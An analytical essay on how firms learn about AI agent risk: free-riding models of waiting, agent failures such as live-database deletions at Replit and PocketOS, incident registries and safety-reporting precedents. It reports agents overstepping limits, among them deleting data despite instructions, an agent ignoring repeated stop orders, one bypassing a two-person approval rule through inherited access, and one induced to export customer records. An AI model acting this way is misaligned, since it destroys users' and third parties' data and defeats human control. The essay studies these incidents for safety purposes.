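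A firm on its own would try the agent only if the chance of harm were below 85%. A second firm raises that threshold slightly through the encouragement effect. Each month without an accident makes both firms more confident, and the firm that goes first gains when the other joins in and shares the testing.

Free-riding isn't inevitable, even when every firm sees all the results. Hörner and colleagues show that firms can reach the best outcome if they all threaten to stop experimenting as soon as one of them does. The threat works when news arrives gradually, but it fails when a single success proves the technology good, because no firm would then refuse to use it. Their analysis doesn't cover accidents, and competing wholesalers seem unlikely to make such a threat.

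Firms may also free-ride on sources other than competitors. *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (Keller and Rady, 2020) models players who receive free background information and experiment less because of it. For agents, such information could be a developer's published test results or a public archive of incidents.

### When results or use are hidden

If Harrow and its rival keep their results secret, neither learns anything by waiting. Waiting is then worth 0 and deploying is worth 0.34, so both deploy.

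| | Firms agree who goes first | Results public, no agreement | Results secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that nobody deploys first | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Chance that both do | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Average number deploying first | 1 | 1.26 | 2 |
| Combined value to the firms | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The two firms do as well here under secrecy as under openness without an agreement. Secrecy duplicates trials, but it also guarantees that at least one firm deploys, which offsets the duplication. If a harmful agent also hurts customers and others outside the firm, secrecy is worse for them because it exposes them to two first-period deployments instead of an average of 1.26.

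Even partial secrecy can end the waiting. If a waiting firm would hear of a harm at its rival with probability r, waiting for the rival's result is worth 0.72r − 0.18, as long as this is positive. This exceeds 0.34, the value of deploying without waiting, only if r is above about 0.72. If firms expect to hear of a smaller share of the harms their rivals discover, each prefers to deploy and find out for itself.

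The example is too short for one firm to learn from the other's behaviour. Over a longer period, a firm that quietly stops using its agent reveals that the trial went badly. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) analyses a game in which two players see each other's choices but not the results. It proves that the players always experiment at least as much as they would if results were public. In equilibria where players don't randomise, and under a mild restriction on how they interpret unexpected moves, they try a bad option less than twice as many times as is socially best. If they try it too few times, the shortfall is less than two trials. For example, if ten trials would be best, the players run between 9 and 19.

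If Harrow keeps using its agent, its rival can't tell whether Harrow has succeeded or is still trying. Harrow may therefore continue after a failure to keep the rival hopeful and running more trials that Harrow can learn from.

This result assumes that there are only two players, that they move in turn and can't talk to each other, and that the option is either good for both or bad for both. The players are also hiding good news, since one success proves that the option works. Hiding an accident is different, because a firm that keeps using a harmful agent to mislead its rival risks another accident. Renault and colleagues therefore support the idea that secrecy can lead to more trials, but their upper limit of twice the best number of trials may not hold for agents. Talking could also help. Renault and colleagues cite a 2015 model by Paul Heidhues, Sven Rady and Philipp Strack in which players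 who can tell each other their results reach the best amount of experimentation if they start out optimistic enough.

Outsiders may often hear about a serious agent accident without knowing how many firms run similar agents. *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2016) studies this situation. A year without a reported database deletion could mean that agents have become safe, or that few firms give them access to a database. Firms that start with the same information come to believe different things, because those that have used agents longer have more reason to take the lack of reported accidents as evidence of safety. They also start using agents at different times, since each has to guess whether the others have begun.

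In this model, firms are better off if they can see each other using agents. A firm that visibly runs an agent without trouble reassures the others and encourages them to deploy too. Most firms in the survey underestimated how many of their peers used AI, which suggests that this reassurance is often missing. If accidents reliably came to light, those firms would worry about agents more than the record justified.

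### How waiting shapes the adoption curve

Griliches explained the S-shaped spread of hybrid maize mainly by differences in profit between regions. *Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners* (Frick and Ishii, 2024) shows that the same curve can arise among identical adopters who wait to see whether bad news emerges. In the model, a large population decides when to adopt a product irreversibly, and each adopter may trigger a public report if the product is bad.

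If people are patient and not too optimistic at the start, only some of them adopt when they get the chance. As time passes without a bad report, the others grow more confident and would stop waiting, except that waiting also becomes more informative because each new adopter is another test and the number of new adopters keeps growing. This growth produces the accelerating first half of the S-shaped adoption curve. Eventually everyone is confident enough to adopt at the first opportunity, and growth slows as fewer people are left to adopt. If people are waiting for good news instead, adoption starts fast and then slows, without the accelerating phase.

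Frick and Ishii's model also implies that spreading information about accidents may not help adopters. Once some adopters are already waiting, making it easier to learn from others leads more of them to wait. This exactly cancels the benefit when adopters are identical, and it can leave them all worse off when they differ. Frick and Ishii call this a saturation effect. It may be weaker for agents than for elective surgery, their own example, because a firm can stop using an agent. The result also leaves out third parties, who would still benefit if fewer firms deployed a harmful agent.

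The adopters in this model ignore the value of their experience to others. *Gradual learning from incremental actions* finds that adopters also ignore this value when feedback arrives slowly instead of in a single report.

### Piloting early and committing late

A firm may also wait because better agents are coming, even if no other firm is running a trial. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy fully now, wait a period, or run a limited pilot and decide later. The model's numbers are illustrative. Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI.

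Waiting is an option in the financial sense, because the firm can deploy later if the technology turns out well and do nothing if it doesn't. The more uncertain the technology's future, the more this option is worth. A pilot keeps the option open and builds skills that the firm can't get by waiting, such as preparing its data, judging an agent's output and handling exceptions.

Suppose full deployment costs Harrow $200,000, and next year's agents will be worth either $180,000 or $300,000 to it, with equal probability. Harrow would deploy only in the better case, for a profit of $100,000, so its expected profit from waiting is $50,000. If a pilot made Harrow 25% better at using agents, they would be worth $225,000 or $375,000. Harrow would then deploy in both cases, and its expected profit would be $100,000. Ignoring discounting, the pilot is worthwhile if it costs less than the $50,000 increase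 in expected profit.

The choice also depends on how much of next year's improvement a system installed today could use. In one of Tewari's examples, immediate deployment is worth −0.098 if the system can use 20% of the improvement, compared with 0.014 for waiting and 0.117 for a pilot. If it can use 80%, immediate deployment is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. Faster progress can therefore make firms keener on AI but less willing to commit to it now, which Tewari calls the AI waiting paradox. Choi's deployment paradox is a separate effect, in which firms hold back because better AI can do more damage.

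Pilots reduce the shortage of trials, but they may add little to public safety knowledge. In Tewari's model, a firm runs a pilot to improve its own skills and knows in advance how much it will learn. A pilot that keeps an agent away from live systems also can't reveal failures like the PocketOS deletion, which depended on a password that gave real access to them.

### Private rewards for going first

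In the two-firm example, when one firm deploys, the other gains 0.20 more by waiting than by deploying too. A private reward for early deployment ends this free-riding if it is worth more than 0.20.

An early deployer may win customers from slower competitors. *Paying for Progress* (2026) examines this motive among hospitals deciding when to offer a new heart-valve treatment. Suppose that a wholesaler that deploys alone takes business worth 0.25 from the one that waits. If one firm deploys, the other then gets 0.29 from waiting and 0.34 from deploying, so both deploy. Competition removes the risk that neither firm tries, but it leads them to duplicate the trial. A single trial would still have a combined value of 0.88, because the customers only move from one wholesaler to the other. When both deploy, the combined value is 0.68.

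Firms that deploy early also gain skills. A rival can read about Harrow's mistake, but reading won't teach its staff which orders an agent tends to misjudge. If such skills are worth more than 0.20 to each firm, both should deploy early, and the duplication is no longer pure waste because each firm has to build its own skills. But the public can't use lessons that competitors can't copy, so the more firms deploy to gain private skills, the less others learn from their trials.

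Vendors can pay firms to go first, for example with a discount or free engineering help. A discount of slightly more than 0.20 for the first customer alone would produce exactly one trial, the best outcome for the two firms. But a vendor wants to sell to both, so it would gain little by stopping at one. Frick and Ishii cite a 1997 model by Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki in which a new seller competes with an established one and early adoption exceeds the social optimum. A vendor might also prefer a customer that keeps quiet about problems, which would reduce what others learn from the subsidised trial.

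Spillovers can benefit pioneers too, if others build on what the pioneers have shared. *Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) finds that faster growth in shared knowledge makes exploring more attractive for everyone, which substantially reduces free-riding. This effect is plausible for software developers who improve one another's tools, but less so for a wholesaler, which is unlikely to get anything back from a competitor that avoids repeating its mistake.

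### Whether the current rush fits the waiting model

Agent use has spread quickly, and most firms in the Bank of England's survey had deployed agents. If free-riding dominated, most firms would be waiting while a few tried agents. The two-firm example suggests several reasons why they have not waited.

Firms may not bear enough of the damage to want to wait. In the example, a firm has a reason to wait only if it expects to lose money in the first period, which happens only if it bears more than 2.5 of the 3 in damage. If it bears 2 and its customers bear 1, deploying is worth 0.74 to the firm and waiting is worth at most 0.54. Both firms therefore deploy, and the free-riding problem disappears because each firm counts only its own share of the damage from the first trial. Vendors' liability caps have the opposite effect because they leave more of the loss with the deployer.

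Firms may also doubt that waiting will teach them much, because large companies have reason to keep failures quiet and lessons about agents can soon go out of date. If a firm expects to hear of only a small share of its competitors' failures, that share is well below the 72% at which waiting becomes worthwhile in the example.

Competition is a third possible reason, and some chief executives in BCG's survey reported that pressure. Most of the others were confident that AI would pay off. Confident firms don't free-ride in Keller and Rady's accident model, so a rush to deploy doesn't by itself show that firms are reckless.

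The waiting models fit better on the question of how much authority firms give their agents. In the Bank of England's survey, almost no firm gave its agents much autonomy. This resembles both the middle range of the accident model, where each firm uses the risky technology for part of its work, and Tewari's advice to pilot early and commit late. Tewari cites a 2026 study by Gandhi and colleagues, which found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after the public launch of a widely used AI assistant in late 2022. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the cut to the value of waiting under uncertainty.

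None of this evidence shows that firms are waiting for each other. A bank that limits its agents may fear its regulator, expect a better model next year or want to avoid a loss. The motive should affect when a firm gives its agents more authority. A free-riding firm would do so after competitors had done it without trouble, and a firm waiting for better technology would do so after a new model came out.

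*Paying for Progress* uses market structure to separate motives among hospitals, and researchers could do the same for firms that deploy agents. A firm without close competitors has nobody to take customers from and fewer similar trials to learn from. If such firms give agents wide authority sooner than others do, free-riding is probably delaying the others. If they do it later, competition for customers probably has the stronger effect.

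## What has been learned from agent failures, and by whom

A firm benefits from letting others try agents first only if it can learn from what happens to them. Vendors can see records from many customers, but often don't know what each customer was trying to do. A deployer knows its own failures in detail, including what they cost, but rarely sees anyone else's. Outsiders, including later adopters, depend on what vendors and deployers publish. All three groups learned something from the database deletions at SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, but vendors could do the most with what they learned.

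### What vendors changed after the deletions

According to Fortune (2025), besides separating test databases from live ones, Replit soon announced better rollback and a planning-only mode in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* adds that developers would have to move changes into the live database themselves.

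Replit has since expanded this protection and now flags changes that could remove data when a user publishes an update. It also lets the user test the app on a copy of the live database. Replit's *Data recovery* page explains how to restore a live database to an earlier point, but customers on the Core plan can go back only seven days. That is enough time to undo a deletion that someone notices at once, but perhaps not to recover from an agent that slowly corrupts records.

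Replit had started on part of this before the deletion. In the forum thread *Best Practice for Managing Dev and Production Environments in a Live Game*, a user complained that a small bug fix had ruined his code, and someone replied that separate databases were already in testing, linking to a post on X about joining the trial. The ID in the post's URL dates it to 2 July 2025, before Lemkin lost his data. Replit therefore already knew about the weakness, and the deletion seems mainly to have sped up the fix.

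By Jer Crane's account, Railway's Jake Cooper first replied that such a deletion "shouldn't be possible" and that the company had tests for it. The tests evidently missed the older API command that the PocketOS agent used. Besides delaying deletions, Railway promised to review how customers choose a token's permissions. Abdelwahab also recommended a newer way to connect agents that uses short-lived tokens and stores none on the user's machine. Tom's Hardware reported that PocketOS and Railway were working together on further improvements.

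Cursor's customers had reported similar failures before the PocketOS deletion. In *Agent decides (again) to wipe entire DB*, a user posted the agent's explanation that it had mistaken a simple data-type error for a fault in the whole database. In *Dropping my local db, even with instructions to avoid destructive operations*, a user reported that the agent had run a reset command that erased merchant records from their local database. Cursor doesn't seem to have published a post-mortem of the PocketOS deletion. It may have changed its product without announcing why, so outsiders can't tell whether it learned from the failure.

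A vendor's fix can protect people who have never heard of the failure behind it. Railway's 48-hour delay covers all of its customers, but it doesn't protect customers of other cloud providers unless those providers copy it.

### What deployers and outsiders learned

Deployers can explain circumstances that a vendor's logs may not show. For example, AWS could see that someone had deleted Alexey Grigorev's course platform, but probably not that he had just changed laptops and copied over an old file.

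SaaStr published its own analysis of the Replit deletion. One of the causes it listed was that the agent couldn't read Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback, so it couldn't guide a user through a recovery. This suggests that giving an agent accurate instructions for undoing its mistakes would be an inexpensive precaution for any vendor. SaaStr judged that Replit's changes dealt with most of the weaknesses it had found.

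In the Railway thread that sungkhum started, one customer acted on what they had read by adding separate backups, and another wished for API keys with limited permissions. Railway already offered project-level tokens, according to Abdelwahab, so at least one customer seems to have known too little about an existing safeguard. Crane similarly complained that Railway's documentation buried a warning that wiping a volume also deletes the volume's backups.

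Retellings of a failure can omit the most useful detail. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's account of the PocketOS incident said that the developer had given the model access to the live system. It left out the stray token, whose power Crane hadn't known about, so readers might conclude that a firm is safe if it never deliberately gives an agent live access. The OECD monitor's summary attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task and doesn't mention the token either. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page does mention a "broadly scoped API token", so its readers could learn what to check.

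Even a careful reader usually can't establish why an agent acted as it did. Ezell and colleagues argue that an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the agent's tools. Public databases rarely contain this material because reporting is voluntary and the material is often sensitive. In the PocketOS case, such records might show whether the agent had seen any evidence that the volume belonged only to the test environment or had guessed.

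Vendors can also struggle to identify what caused a failure. When OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering update to GPT-4o, it could say only that several training changes may have combined to produce the behaviour, even though it had far more information than any outsider.

### Why similar deletions kept happening

Within ten months of the Replit deletion, agents had also deleted live databases at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe several related failures from 2025 and 2026:

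- Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's cache when it erased a user's entire drive partition.
- Anthropic's Claude Cowork removed a folder holding about 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop.
- An agent built with the software OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails while its owner repeatedly told it to stop.
- Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, chose to delete and recreate a live environment, and an AWS service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

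Some of the people involved may not have heard about earlier failures. The AI Incident Database included The Register's report on the Replit deletion, but few small firms are likely to check the database before they deploy an agent. Ignorance doesn't explain every case, though. The owner of the deleted emails was a director at Meta who works on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. The Kiro outage was at least the second such disruption at AWS within months, and the company tightened its review rules only afterwards.

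A firm can also follow a lesson too literally. After the Replit deletion, the obvious advice was to keep test and live databases apart. PocketOS already had a separate test environment, but a stray token let the agent get from there to the live one. The broader lesson was to check every credential an agent could find, but the news about Replit gave PocketOS little reason to think of that.

Some deployers knew the advice and rejected it. Grigorev saved at most about $120 a year by ignoring his agent's advice to keep two sites apart. If he had expected an accident to cost him $5,000, separating them would have been worth the money only if it cut the annual chance of an accident by at least 2.4 percentage points. Before the deletion, he could reasonably have thought the risk was lower than that. This calculation leaves out the day his students lost.

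Growth in use can also hide learning. In an index compiled by Trout and colleagues, AI use grew about 4.4-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, which means it tripled about every nine months. If each unit of use became a third as likely to cause a deletion over that time, the number of deletions would stay the same.

All of these explanations are probably partly right. To tell how much each one contributed, researchers would need to know how many agents could delete live data in July 2025 and in April 2026, but nobody has published those figures.

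### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, gathered 602 candidate events from 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, vendors' disclosures, court records and news reports. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records from 2022 to early September 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. The researchers acknowledge a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

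They separated events that harmed someone from events that only demonstrated a danger. In a responsible disclosure, a researcher or vendor reports a weakness in a product, often before anyone has exploited it.

| How the event came to light | Records | Records with actual harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure, with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
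| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

In 336 of the records, a generative AI agent itself took the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. The 24% is a share of published events, not of all the tasks agents completed, so it doesn't measure how often agents do harm. If agents had completed 10 million tasks in the period, 81 harmful ones would be about eight in a million, and if they had completed 10 billion, about eight in a billion. The registry doesn't show which is closer, and it leaves out harm that nobody published.

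The share of harmful records also depends on how much researchers publish. A single security research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them harmful. Without that site, the share rises to 31%. If the site had published another 75 harmless demonstrations, the share would have fallen to about 20% without any change in how safe the agents were.

The same problem affects comparisons between types of agent. Harm appears in 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents but only 8% of those for assistants. But disclosures and demonstrations, which almost never involve harm, make up 92% of the assistants' records and 44% of the autonomous agents'. Among safety failures alone, harm occurred in all four of the assistants' records and in 13 of the 16 for fully autonomous agents. These records therefore can't establish that greater autonomy is more dangerous, though it may well be.

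The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. None of the registry's safety failures, including the database deletions, involved an attacker. An agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still delete a live database during routine work. Test designers could use the published failures to write cases with misleading file names, stray passwords or interrupted tasks.

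Later adopters will learn less about which precautions work. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't report how the safeguards performed, and none of the records establishes what access the agent had to its tools. Safeguards that work also rarely make the news, so if a confirmation step stops 99 deletions and fails once, the public record may contain only the failure.

A quotation also proves only that someone made a claim. Kumar and colleagues say the Replit deletion caused real data loss, although Lemkin later recovered his data. As with the OECD's entries, an alarming first report can persist after it has been corrected.

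### Who was harmed in 695 incidents

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues collected 3,754 entries from two public archives, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. They searched for products that met their definition of an agent and read the linked reports. They then removed duplicates, cases without an actual failure, and failures that didn't arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it. That left 695 incidents, which they sorted into 12 kinds of failure.

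Their definition of an agent includes chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot. In 453 of the incidents, a person was involved in every contribution the system made. The systems in the other 242 took the lead, so they are closer to the agents firms now deploy.

All 12 kinds of failure occurred in both groups but took different forms. For example, an assistant might give a wrong answer that someone can still reject, while an agent acts on the wrong answer before anyone sees it. In 60 incidents, people could see that something was wrong but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those involved high autonomy. The PocketOS deletion was one of them. The most common failure, in 261 incidents, was an agent going beyond what the user thought they had delegated. One journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

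In many of the high-autonomy cases, the people harmed had never used the agent. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't restore that person's place. At a financial firm, an attacker persuaded an agent to export 45,000 customer records. Lovable, which builds apps from written descriptions, produced a login check with its logic reversed. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one exposed the records of 18,697 users. None of the people harmed in these cases could have stopped the agent, and most of them probably didn't know it existed.

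Wang and colleagues don't report what share of incidents harmed outsiders. The two archives don't record who bore the harm, how autonomous the system was, or whether anyone could undo the damage. The study confirms that third parties repeatedly suffer losses, but without these data it can't provide the missing estimate of T, the third-party losses in the earlier comparison of private and social costs.

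The archives also miss many incidents. Wang and colleagues found 20 entries with "agent" in the title in one archive and 16 in the other, with six in both, for a total of 30 different incidents. If the archives had collected their entries independently, a standard formula for estimating unseen populations would put the total at 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53, so about 23 would be in neither. The number missing is probably higher, because both archives rely on news reports and are likely to miss the same unpublicized failures.

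### Whether AI fails less often for each use

The number of incidents can rise even as AI becomes more reliable, if use grows faster. Trout and colleagues wanted a measure for AI like road deaths per mile driven. Their study presents an analysis by AIUC, which sells insurance for AI agents. The analysis is based on public data from 2023 to 2025.

The analysis combines several signs of trouble into an incident index and several measures of activity into a usage index, both set to 1 in 2023. By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Two years separate these figures, so their square roots give the average annual growth. Incidents grew 1.94-fold a year, which is close to doubling. Use grew 4.39-fold, an increase of 339% a year, which the study rounds to 350%. The ratio of incidents to use in 2025 was

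3.77 / 19.26 = 0.196,

or about 20% of its 2023 level. That is a fall of about 80% over two years, or 56% a year.

Each index is the average of the series in the table, each divided by its 2023 value where one exists. Business spending counts twice because most of the other usage measures reflect consumers.

| Series | Index | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in the AI Incident Database | Incidents | Press interest changes, and routine failures go unreported |
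| OpenAI's content notices, moderation and child-safety reports | Incidents | They rise when the company looks harder |
| Anthropic's account bans and child-safety reports | Incidents | They include harm that the company prevented |
| Lawsuits over generative AI | Incidents | They are mostly American, and a claim is not proof of harm |
| Monthly Gemini users and weekly ChatGPT users | Usage | They don't show how much each person uses AI |
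| Daily ChatGPT messages | Usage | There is no figure for 2023 |
| Tokens, the units of text that models process | Usage | Newer models use many more for the same task |
| Business spending on access to models | Usage | It leaves out in-house models and ignores falling prices |

None of these series separates autonomous agents from other AI systems. An account ban for abusing a chatbot can raise the incident index, but an agent that quietly corrupts a firm's invoices probably won't affect it.

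When the analysts left out one series at a time, the 2025 ratio ranged from 11% to 31% of its 2023 level, so the fall doesn't depend on any single series. When they left out two at a time, the ratio fell in 35 of 36 cases. The exception relied only on the two companies' disclosures, which have large gaps in 2023. These tests check whether the result depends on the choice of series, but they can't correct a bias that most of the series share.

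A comparison within one company gives a much smaller improvement. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold. Moderation per message fell by about 12%, compared with 56% a year for the combined ratio. This comparison has its own bias, because better detection would have raised the moderation figures even if users' behaviour hadn't changed.

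Better technology is one explanation for the fall. Trout and colleagues suggest that users also learned which tasks AI does reliably. People may have added many low-risk uses, such as AI summaries in web searches, making the average use safer without any change in the riskier ones. Underreporting could also account for the fall. If the true rate of incidents per use had stayed the same, incidents would have grown 19.26-fold. For the index to rise only 3.77-fold, the proportion of incidents that reached the public record would have to fall by about 80%, for example from 10% to 2%. A drop that large is possible for failures that have become routine.

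Even if incidents per use really have fallen to about a fifth of their former level, a roughly fivefold rise in the average loss per incident would leave harm per use unchanged. Trout and colleagues see signs that the worst losses are growing. They cite a lawsuit against Google in which a solar company, Wolf River Electric, blames false statements by Google's AI search feature for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. The index counts that case as one lawsuit, just as it would count a much smaller claim.

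### How quickly lessons go out of date

About nine months passed between the deletions at SaaStr and PocketOS. If the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles every four months, as Trout and colleagues estimate, it grew almost fivefold in that time. An early deployer's findings about what an agent can't do may therefore mislead a firm that starts a year later.

Findings about how often an agent fails can also become outdated. In the Anthropic tests described earlier, a newer model failed on destructive tasks far less often than an older one. A deployer could spend far too much on supervision if it relied on the old result, or too little if it relied on the new one and later switched to a cheaper model that fails more often.

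Delays in publication matter more when a lesson is short-lived. Suppose a firm takes three months to investigate a failure and publish its findings. If the fault is specific to a model that firms use for eight months, other firms can benefit for only five, so the delay wastes 38% of the lesson's useful life. If the fault lies in how a cloud service handles deletions and stays relevant for five years, the same delay wastes 5%. Vendors can act before they publish anything, so they probably benefit most from short-lived lessons.

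The longest-lasting lessons are about the systems around the model. Wang and colleagues argue that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how a firm deploys it. Different agents caused the deletions at SaaStr and PocketOS, but both could destroy live data without anyone's approval. Limiting the agents' permissions would have helped in both cases, regardless of the model.

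| Precaution | Failure that showed the need | What could weaken it later |
|---|---|---|
| Separate backups that the agent can't access | PocketOS, DataTalks.Club | Nobody checks that they still work |
| A delay before deletions become final | PocketOS | An agent finds a command that skips the delay |
| Narrow permissions | PocketOS, Kiro | An agent finds or inherits wider ones |
| Human approval for risky actions | DataTalks.Club | People approve without looking |
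| Written instructions not to delete | Replit | A new model interprets them differently |

Written instructions are the least reliable precaution in the table. Neither Replit's agent nor the OpenClaw agent obeyed an order to stop. The owner of the emails had to go to her computer and shut the OpenClaw agent down. Wang and colleagues point out that a written instruction reaches the agent through the same channel as its other instructions, so the agent may prioritize something else.

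Human approval is a stronger safeguard, but people may pay less attention after months without trouble. Wang and colleagues cite a fatal Tesla crash in which the driver, who had used Autopilot regularly for months, had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was on. An employee who has approved a thousand harmless commands may be just as inattentive to the next one. Amazon's rule that two people approve changes to live systems failed for a different reason, because the Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the rule.

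More capable agents may also defeat controls that stopped weaker ones. Permission limits work only if the software that enforces them is secure. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic's Mythos-class models, running without safeguards, found previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A backup disconnected from the network is safer because an agent can't reach it with a stolen password or a software flaw. But someone still has to test that the backup can be restored, and an automatic test like Grigorev's needs a connection that an agent might also find.

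## Reporting systems that turn private failures into shared knowledge

A firm that learns from an agent's failure usually gains nothing by telling anyone else. Suppose Harrow could publish an account of its deleted orders that would save 200 other wholesalers $1,000 each, or $200,000 in total. Harrow would receive none of that money and would face embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. Other industries have had the same problem, and some have built reporting systems that partly solve it.

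### Why firms keep failures private

Fear of lawsuits can stop a firm from writing down what went wrong. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others about how firms respond to cyberattacks. When a firm is sued, American law lets it withhold some communications with its lawyers and documents it prepared for litigation, so firms often put lawyers in charge of the investigation. Those lawyers commonly restrict who inside the firm sees the findings, refuse to share documents with insurers or regulators, and tell the investigators not to recommend improvements. Increasingly, they ask for no final report.

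Recent court decisions may have made this worse. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* describes a 2021 case in which a company's lawyers commissioned their own report on a breach. The court refused to protect it, partly because the company also used it for business purposes. Fixing a security weakness is a business purpose, so a report that helps engineers is harder to keep out of court than one that only lawyers read. In *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege*, republished in January 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster still advises companies to make legal protection a priority from the start. Companies would probably respond the same way if an agent leaked customer data.

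Reputation and competition also discourage disclosure, since customers may leave and rivals can copy the fix for free. Confidentiality clauses can prohibit disclosure altogether, and Ezell and colleagues point out that they can prevent a firm from sharing an agent's logs with outside investigators. The logs may also reveal a vendor's trade secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving agents, warns that fear of exposing intellectual property leads to under-reporting.

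Insurers could pool their claims data, but each hopes to use its own data to set better prices than its competitors. Trout and colleagues say that American antitrust law doesn't stop insurers from pooling this data. They also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information. They argue that insurers have less reason to hoard data about agents because it goes out of date within months. But an insurer with better data for six months could still win customers at the next renewal.

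### Aviation, anesthesia, nuclear power and cyber insurance

| System | Who reports | What protects them | Who analyses the reports | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System, 1975 | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else | Anonymity, and often a waiver of penalties | NASA | The public |
| Closed Claims Project, mid-1980s | Malpractice insurers | Anonymous records | Anesthesiologists | The public, through journals |
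| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, 1979 | Nuclear plant operators | Confidential evaluations | The institute and engineers from other plants | Mainly members |
| CyberAcuView, 2021 | Cyber insurers | Ownership by members | CyberAcuView | Mainly members |

The aviation reporting system followed the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain in Virginia in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no established way to pass the warning on. Flying's *ASRS* identifies this gap as the reason for the new system.

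The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started the programme but soon handed the reports to NASA, because pilots were more likely to confess to an agency that couldn't suspend their licences. The FAA's circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains the procedure. The reporter's name is on a detachable strip, which NASA stamps and posts back without keeping a copy. NASA then deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA can't use the report to punish anyone, although NASA passes on reports of accidents and crimes with names attached.

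The returned strip is also valuable to the pilot. The FAA can still record a violation it learns of from another source, but it won't fine or suspend a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, was the pilot's first in five years, and did not involve an accident, a crime or a lack of competence. A separate rule, the FAA's *14CFR Part193* (2022), lets the agency withhold other voluntary safety reports from the public if releasing them would discourage reporting.

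NASA turns the reports into alerts, newsletters and a public database, and contacts manufacturers such as Boeing directly. Trout and colleagues call this and similar aviation programmes highly effective, but the size of the effect is unknown. Kumar and colleagues note that because people choose what to report, the number of reports can't show how often something happens or whether it is becoming rarer. The effect is also hard to separate from that of other safety measures introduced at the same time. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA required large airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

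The anesthesia project used records that insurers already had. In the early 1980s, anesthesiologists were 3% of insured American doctors but accounted for 11% of the money paid for patient injuries, and their premiums were soaring. *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999) describes how volunteer anesthesiologists visited insurers and read the files of claims that had been settled or decided. They recorded each case on a standard form without naming the patient, doctor, hospital or insurer. By 1999 the project had more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurance organisations.

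The first 900 files included 14 healthy young patients whose hearts suddenly stopped during spinal anesthesia. Six died and the others suffered permanent brain damage. No single hospital would have seen enough of these cases to notice a pattern. The researchers recommended giving adrenaline earlier, and later studies supported the advice.

The project also found that many injuries began with breathing problems. *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (Caplan, Posner and colleagues, 1990) attributed 34% of 1,541 claims to them and judged most of the injuries preventable with better monitoring. In *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps*, reviewers estimated that monitors for blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide might have prevented 93% of the preventable accidents. The reviewers already knew how each case had ended, which probably made prevention look easier than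 it was. The profession's new standards required both kinds of monitoring, and insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the recommended practices.

Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and describe the project as a major reason. The starting figure predates the project by several years, so some of the fall may have come before it began. In *Anesthesia safety*, Lagasse reviewed published studies and recent records from two university-based practices and concluded instead that death rates had stayed fairly stable. He also concluded that studies disagreed partly because they defined anesthesia deaths differently.

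The project's data can't settle the dispute because they don't include the number of operations. Deaths and brain damage fell from 56% of claims in the 1970s to 31% in the early 1990s. The same change would appear if severe injuries stayed constant and claims for minor ones nearly tripled. Cheney takes the drop in premiums as evidence that severe injuries did fall, but acknowledges that the profession might have adopted the monitoring standards without the project.

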